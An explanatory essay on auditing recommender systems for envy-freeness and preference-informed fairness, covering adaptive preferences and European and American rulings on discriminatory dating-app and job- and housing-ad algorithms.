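*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that comes closer. A browser extension intercepts posts as they arrive and can move them from one participant's feed to another's. It can also insert questions such as "Are you interested in this post?", which are better evidence of preference than clicks. Outsiders usually can't see every post a platform could have shown someone, but an envy audit needs only the posts it showed other people. Those people would also have to be participants, so the results would apply only to the kinds of people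 who volunteer.

The extension takes time to process a feed. In an experiment with 1,256 users of X, it delayed the first posts by about three seconds, and only 24 people mentioned noticing. An auditor should delay users' own recommendations by the same amount, or people may seem to prefer their own only because those load faster.

An audit of a feed full of friends' posts would find little envy even if the platform hid the best posts from some users, because few people want to see a stranger's family photos. On dating sites, people may also envy how often the site shows someone else to potential partners. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* includes the absence of this envy in its definition of double envy-freeness, which must hold on both sides of the market. Testing for this envy would change what those potential partners see, so the auditor would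 have to protect them as well.

#### Consent and privacy

Piccardi and colleagues say that changing people's feeds requires their consent, and advise researchers to explain which data they don't collect. Saveski and colleagues didn't ask for informed consent, because describing the design could have biased the results. Their university's review board approved the study, and participants chose to install the extension and press a button to swap feeds. In an envy audit, people could agree to see some recommendations made for other users without being told which ones.

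The people whose recommendations the auditor borrows also need protection. A feed full of fertility clinic advertisements reveals something about the person it was meant for. The auditor should never disclose whose recommendations a participant is seeing, and should leave out items that are sensitive or could identify someone.

Even when participants consent, an audit burdens a few people for everyone's benefit. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki, 2025) studies a related problem in systems that learn by trying things out. Suppose two drivers ask an app for a route each morning, and each of two routes has a random quality from 0 to 1 that stays the same all morning. The app sends the first driver down route A. If its quality is at least 0.5, the second driver gets it too, and otherwise gets route B. On average, the first driver gets a quality of 0.5 and the second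 gets 0.625. The gap between their totals grows steadily if the same driver always asks first, but typically grows only with the square root of the number of days if the order is random. An auditor can likewise spread the burden by drawing new participants for each audit.

### Quicker checks

Experiments are slow, so a platform may want to run faster checks between them. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, propose a measure that uses only past data. For each pair of users, it multiplies their similarity by the difference in how well the system serves them, then averages the products over all pairs. Service quality could be measured as the share of ten recommendations that match what the user later chose. On four datasets, computing this measure took less than 40 seconds per recommender, while the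 envy formulas took up to 34 minutes.

However, it doesn't measure envy. If eight of one user's recommendations are good and only two of a similar user's are, the measure treats the difference as unfair even if the second user would be no better off with the first user's list. It also relies on records of what people chose, which are usually incomplete. An auditor can still use such measures to decide whom to test first. A system fails the audit if even one user is envious, however the auditor found that user, but a pass is informative only if the auditor sampled users at random.

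Auditors don't need an experiment when people have ranked everything the system can give them. *Verification of Stochastic Dominance Envy-Freeness in Time Proportional to Input Size* (Choi, 2026) presents a fast check for items that only one person can have, such as time slots in a laboratory. The program goes down person i's ranking once and counts how many of the items so far belong to each person. The allocation fails the check for person i if anyone else's count ever exceeds i's. Each item has one owner, so after each item the program only has to compare that owner's count with i's.

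For example, suppose i ranks four slots in the order A, B, C, D, and has B and C while j has A and D. After the first slot, j has one and i has none, so i fails. If they swapped slots, i would fail at the third slot, when j would have two and i only one.

Earlier methods compared every pair of people separately. With 10,000 people and 10,000 slots, that takes roughly a trillion steps, while Choi's method takes about 100 million. Choi's method can also check a looser standard, which ignores i's favorite item in the other person's share. As with any test based on rankings, i may fail the test without feeling envy.

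## When differing preferences do not justify a disparity

If an envy audit shows that people like what a system gives them at least as much as what it gives others, the difference in treatment is fair under preference-informed individual fairness (PIIF). This assumes that a departure from equal treatment is morally acceptable if the person concerned prefers it. Kim and colleagues concede that this assumption conflicts with some principles of anti-discrimination. It is also hard to reconcile with recent rulings in the Netherlands and France against systems that learn from their users' behavior.

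### Preferences that adjust to what is available

In the fable of the sour grapes, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they aren't ripe, and then doesn't envy anyone who has grapes. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called such preferences **adaptive**. A person stops wanting something because it is out of reach, without realizing that this is why.

Some changes of this kind are not suspect, such as when people try something and find that they dislike it, or deliberately train themselves to want less. Elster distinguished adaptation from experience by asking what happens once the option becomes available. A fox who has tasted the grapes and disliked them will still refuse them, while a fox who was only consoling himself will want them again.

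In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen describes a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, yet only 2.5% of them said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of widowers. An official who handed out medical care according to these answers would have given nearly all of it to the men.

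Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes a case closer to job advertising. Jayamma, a woman in the Indian state of Kerala, carried bricks at a kiln for decades. Men could move up to better-paid work molding bricks, but women never did. Jayamma didn't protest, because she thought this was the way things were.

PIIF relies on people's preferences at the time they are measured. Suppose Anna and Ben are equally qualified, so the distance between them is 0, and a site shows Ben a mechanic's job and Anna an office job. Anna has never met a female mechanic. She values the mechanic's job at 0.3 and the office job at 0.5, so the policy passes. If a year of seeing mechanics' jobs had raised her value for the mechanic's job to 0.9, the same policy would have failed by 0.4. The site's earlier decisions about what to show her can therefore determine whether its current decisions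 count as fair.

An envy audit might not detect this. The auditor would show Anna some mechanics' jobs for a few days, record that she ignored them, and conclude that she had no reason for envy. Elster's test takes longer, because someone has to make the option really available and wait. Until someone does, an auditor can't tell whether Anna's preference is adaptive, since plenty of people prefer office work after considering the alternatives.

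### Jobs people never see, and jobs nobody offers

People can also not want a job because they don't know about it. Suppose that 2.5% of the women on a site would click on a mechanic's job, and the site tries the advertisement on 40 of them. There is a 36% chance that none of them clicks. If the site then classifies women as uninterested, it will stop showing them the job and never collect the data that would correct the error. Trying the advertisement on 200 women would reduce this chance to 0.6%.

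A critic of Facebook's job advertising argued in an AppleMagazine interview that people should have the opportunity to pursue something, especially a job, even if their group has shown little interest in it in the past.

The list of outcomes may also be biased, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a site lists a well-paid job with a 60-hour week and a badly paid one with regular hours. Most parents of young children choose the second and envy nobody, so the site passes both envy-freeness and PIIF. They would have preferred a well-paid job with regular hours, but both tests compare only people's shares of the existing list, so they can't detect what is missing from it. The employers are more at fault here than the site, because they set the hours.

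### Equal treatment regardless of preference

The objections so far are about the quality of the preferences, but the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman gives a reason to think that even a well-informed preference may not justify a disparity. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), she argues that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans some of them, that is, treats them as having lower moral worth.

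Hellman asks us to imagine a school principal who tells students with surnames from A to M to sit on one side of a hall and the rest to sit on the other, which is harmless. If the principal instead separates Black students from white ones, that is wrong even if both sides have equally good seats, because the history of segregation gives the second instruction a meaning that the first one lacks. This meaning doesn't depend on what the principal intended or how the students feel, so the separation would still be wrong if every student liked their side.

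On this view, a site that keeps women away from traditionally male jobs might wrong them even if they are all content. But Hellman's argument doesn't rule out every difference. Showing parents more toys than non-parents demeans nobody, so preferences can justify that difference.

It is less clear how the argument applies to software that sorts people without their knowledge. Users see only their own advertisements and may never learn of a pattern. Hellman's account doesn't require anyone to feel demeaned, so secrecy is not a complete defense. But people can reasonably disagree about what an automated pattern expresses, and the account includes nothing an auditor could measure.

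PIIF also leaves out effects on other people. If Anna is happy with her office job, the difference between her job and Ben's is fair under PIIF. But when few women become mechanics, younger women have fewer examples to follow, and their preferences may adapt.

### Why preferences should still count

If regulators disregarded every preference that might be adaptive, they would have to decide what people ought to want. They would probably be wrong most often about people with unusual tastes. Kim and colleagues warn that these people may also lose out under individual fairness when everyone gets the majority's favorite. People outside disadvantaged groups adapt their preferences too. A man who has never considered working in a nursery may have adjusted to his options just as Anna did, so nobody can treat the majority's wishes as neutral.

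Sen and Nussbaum argue that society should guarantee real opportunities and leave it to each person whether to use them. For example, someone who is fasting eats as little as someone who is starving, but only the person who is fasting could have chosen to eat.

For a job site, this suggests giving preferences less weight when deciding which jobs to tell people about than when choosing among jobs they already know. Most people can easily ignore an advertisement for a job they don't want. But if equally qualified people have considered the same jobs and chosen differently, giving them all the same odds of being assigned each job would harm them for no good reason, because they could end up in jobs they don't want.

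A designer can build this into the linear program for PIIF with an exposure floor. For each important outcome c, everyone who is eligible must see it with at least some minimum probability q_c:

π_i(c) ≥ q_c

If everyone is eligible for the same outcomes and the minimums add up to no more than 1, some policy always satisfies both this floor and PIIF, because the designer can give everyone the same lottery, with each outcome at or above its minimum. With minimums of 5% for each of four kinds of job, 80% of what each person sees can still follow their preferences. The site would also keep collecting evidence about jobs it might otherwise have stopped showing to some groups. But some people would see advertisements they really don't want.

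### A dating app that followed its users' tastes

The case that most directly concerns users' preferences involves Breeze, a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 active users a month. Breeze shows each user only a handful of profiles a day, and its algorithm favors those likely to lead to a match. If both people like each other, the app arranges a date instead of opening a chat.

*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes how the dating app Breeze came to suspect its own algorithm of discriminating. Some users had complained that they saw too little ethnic diversity, and an internal check suggested that the app was less likely to show dark-skinned users than light-skinned ones. The algorithm used profile texts and past likes, and had no access to photographs or information about ethnicity. Breeze's explanation was that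 people often prefer to date within their own ethnic group and most of its users were light-skinned, so dark-skinned users had a lower predicted chance of a match.

Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which reviews possible cases of discrimination, whether the law allowed it to correct this. In September 2023 the Institute replied that the law required it to. Users are legally free to choose their dates by ethnicity, but Breeze provides a service, and an app that works worse for dark-skinned users gives them less access to it.

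The Institute classified this as **indirect discrimination**, in which an apparently neutral practice puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a practice is lawful if the company has an **objective justification**, which requires three things:

- The practice has a legitimate aim.
- It is an appropriate way to achieve that aim.
- It is necessary, so no workable alternative would achieve the aim with less harm.

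Breeze had not offered a justification, and the Institute didn't examine whether one existed. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have had one. European courts don't accept purely economic aims as a justification, but helping people find suitable partners is more than that, and the algorithm probably produces more matches than random suggestions would. Breeze would have had difficulty showing that no other algorithm could do this with less harm to dark-skinned users. They also point out that the Institute accepted Breeze's suspicions without a statistical analysis. So the decision establishes only that a company can't rely on users' tastes to justify such a disparity without making the case, and leaves open whether that case could ever succeed.

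The algorithm may also have exaggerated those tastes. Recommender systems tend to show popular items more often than their popularity warrants, which researchers call **popularity bias**. If users like 12% of the light-skinned profiles they see and 10% of the dark-skinned ones, an app that always picks the profiles most likely to be liked could show only light-skinned people in its few daily recommendations.

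PIIF would not have justified the result either. Its test is whether dark-skinned users prefer how often the app shows them to how often it shows others. Other people's preferences lowered their visibility, and those preferences cannot justify a disparity under PIIF.

Breeze was also worried that improving dark-skinned users' chances would count as positive discrimination, which Dutch law allows only within limits. In 2019, Eindhoven University of Technology reserved all its academic vacancies for women, which the Institute found too broad. It later approved a version restricted to disciplines where women made up less than 35% of staff. The Institute decided that Breeze didn't need to meet the conditions for positive discrimination, because removing a disadvantage gives nobody a privileged position.

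### Job advertisements in the Netherlands

On February 18, 2025, in opinion 2025-17, the Institute found that Facebook indirectly discriminated by sex when it showed job advertisements to Dutch users. Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group, and Global Witness had brought the case against Meta Ireland, which manages Facebook's advertisements in Europe. Global Witness's experiments had found that Facebook showed some job advertisements mostly to men and others mostly to women.

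In such cases, the complainants must first present facts that create a presumption of discrimination, which the company must then refute. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute held that the experiments were enough to create this presumption and that Meta had failed to refute it. Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, quotes the opinion's reasoning that Meta acknowledged that a user's gender could be part of the algorithm and did not refute that using gender could promote stereotyping.

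A company can rebut the presumption of discrimination with the right evidence. In October 2023 the Institute considered a complaint from a dark-skinned student who said that her university's exam software had trouble recognizing her face. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that the university rebutted the presumption by proving that the software had not disadvantaged her compared with light-skinned students.

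Neither the law firm nor CNN reports that Meta defended the pattern by arguing that women wanted different jobs, though Facebook had come close to that argument in its public reply to the earlier British findings. Users' behavior instead counted against Meta. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* summarizes the opinion as saying that the algorithm learns from clicks, so it can form a biased picture of a user and reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it. The Institute held that Meta had a duty to investigate how much stereotyping occurred and to neutralize it, and that Meta hadn't shown it had done so.

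A defense based on clicks would also have been weak because clicks may explain how the disparity arose, but they don't refute its existence. Meta would still have needed an objective justification, which means arguing that the disparity was necessary while running a system in the United States that evens out the audiences of job advertisements. It might have helped to show both kinds of job to large random samples of women and men and ask which they preferred, since Meta would then have had at least some evidence against the presumption.

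The opinion is not legally binding. The Institute cannot force Meta to change its algorithm, although some reports, such as HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, said it had ordered the company to do so. A court that later heard the case would still have to consider the Institute's findings. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told CNN that the opinion could also lead the country's data protection regulator to impose fines or require changes to particular algorithms.

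Meta declined to comment. Twenty months later, in an October 2026 interview for Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann still cited the opinion as official confirmation of the discrimination.

### The French decision

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. Two French women's organizations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, had complained with help from Global Witness. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes the central finding that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender".

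The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) summarizes the reasoning in decision 2025-182 without naming the platform. Women made up 94% of the people who saw an advertisement for a childcare job, and men made up 85% of those who saw one for a pilot. The authority concluded that these figures created a presumption of indirect discrimination. It found that men missed some opportunities because they were less likely to see jobs in fields dominated by women. It also found that women missed opportunities in fields dominated by men, and lost more if those jobs were better paid.

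On this reasoning, the harm is losing the chance to see the job. A woman who loses that chance is harmed whether or not she would have clicked, so evidence that most women wouldn't have clicked doesn't remove the harm. The decision is close to Sen and Nussbaum's position because it protects the opportunity and leaves the choice to the user. But like the Dutch opinion, it started from a presumption, which a company with better evidence could try to refute.

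Meta rejected the decision in early November, as Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* reported. In the public statement that HRD quotes, the company said only that it disagreed and was "assessing our options", and made no argument about what users want.

This decision isn't binding either. The authority recommended that the platform make its job advertising non-discriminatory within three months, a deadline that passed in January 2026. When someone ignores a recommendation, the authority can issue a formal demand with a new deadline. If that fails too, it can publish a special report in the government's official journal that names the offender. In its annual report, published in April 2026, the Défenseur des droits ends its account of the case with the recommendation and mentions no response from the platform.

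### The American housing settlement

In the United States, a lawsuit produced an actual change to the software. The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. It made three main allegations:

- Facebook let advertisers use protected characteristics, such as race and sex, to choose who could see housing advertisements.
- It offered a tool that found users similar to those on an advertiser's list, and the tool took some of these characteristics into account.
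- Its delivery algorithm relied on them too when it chose who would see an advertisement among the people the advertiser had selected.

Meta agreed to retire the tool for housing advertisements, pay the legal maximum penalty of $115,054, and build a new system, later named the Variance Reduction System. This system makes the audience that sees an advertisement more similar to the audience eligible to see it.

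In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets for the end of that year, which covered only housing advertisements with more than 300 views. The variance had to be no more than 10% for sex in 91.7% of these advertisements, and no more than 10% for estimated race or ethnicity in 81% of them.

None of these figures depends on who wanted the homes. Disregarding preferences is easier to defend for housing than for the hair product that later researchers used to test the system, because nearly everyone needs somewhere to live and a family can't consider a home it hasn't heard about. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether predicted interest could have justified the original pattern.

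Meta didn't make the same changes worldwide, which Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness told Dotto was "outrageous." Under the settlement, Meta's obligation to run the system and the court's oversight both ended on June 27, 2026, but the Fair Housing Act still applies to the company.

### Questions before accepting a preference

An auditor can use four questions to test the claim that a group gets an outcome less often because its members don't want it.

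A job seeker who ticks "no night shifts" has stated a preference, and a site can usually act on it. A model's prediction that she won't click on a night job is weaker evidence, because she may never have had the chance to click on one. When a company relies on such predictions, the auditor should find out how often it checks them by asking users, and whether the errors are larger for some groups.

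**Did people see the other options?** The auditor can check how many members of the group saw each kind of job before the system learned to stop showing it. In the mechanics' jobs example, 40 views were too few to find some interest, and 200 were probably enough. The auditor should also look for options missing from the list and check whether interest rises after people have seen an option for several months. If it does, the earlier lack of interest was probably adaptive or due to missing information.

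A preference does not justify a disparity if it belongs to someone other than the person who bears the disadvantage, as it did on Breeze. Nor does a group's average preference justify a disparity for every member. If 90% of women would rather not be mechanics, that is no reason to hide the job from the other 10%, and a system that can't tell the two groups apart should show the job to all women from time to time. Someone who does prefer a different outcome should be able to confirm this and later change their mind.

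Whether the law allows a preference to count depends on whose preference it is and where the case arises. Courts have often refused to let companies discriminate to please their customers. In 1971 a US appeals court ruled that passengers' preference for female flight attendants didn't justify Pan Am's refusal to hire men for the job. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a customer's wish not to deal with an employee in a headscarf didn't make going without one a genuine requirement of her job.

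Companies have had more success defending disparities by pointing to the preferences of the workers themselves. In the 1980s the US government accused the retailer Sears of keeping women out of well-paid commission sales jobs. Sears replied that fewer women were interested in them. The historian Alice Kessler-Harris testified for the government that women's choices had always depended on which jobs employers opened to them, which is essentially the argument from adaptive preferences. Sears won, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. But Sears had surveys and testimony from its store managers about what women wanted, and the government hadn't called any woman to testify that Sears had turned her down. A platform whose only evidence is clicks on the advertisements it chose to show would have a much weaker case.
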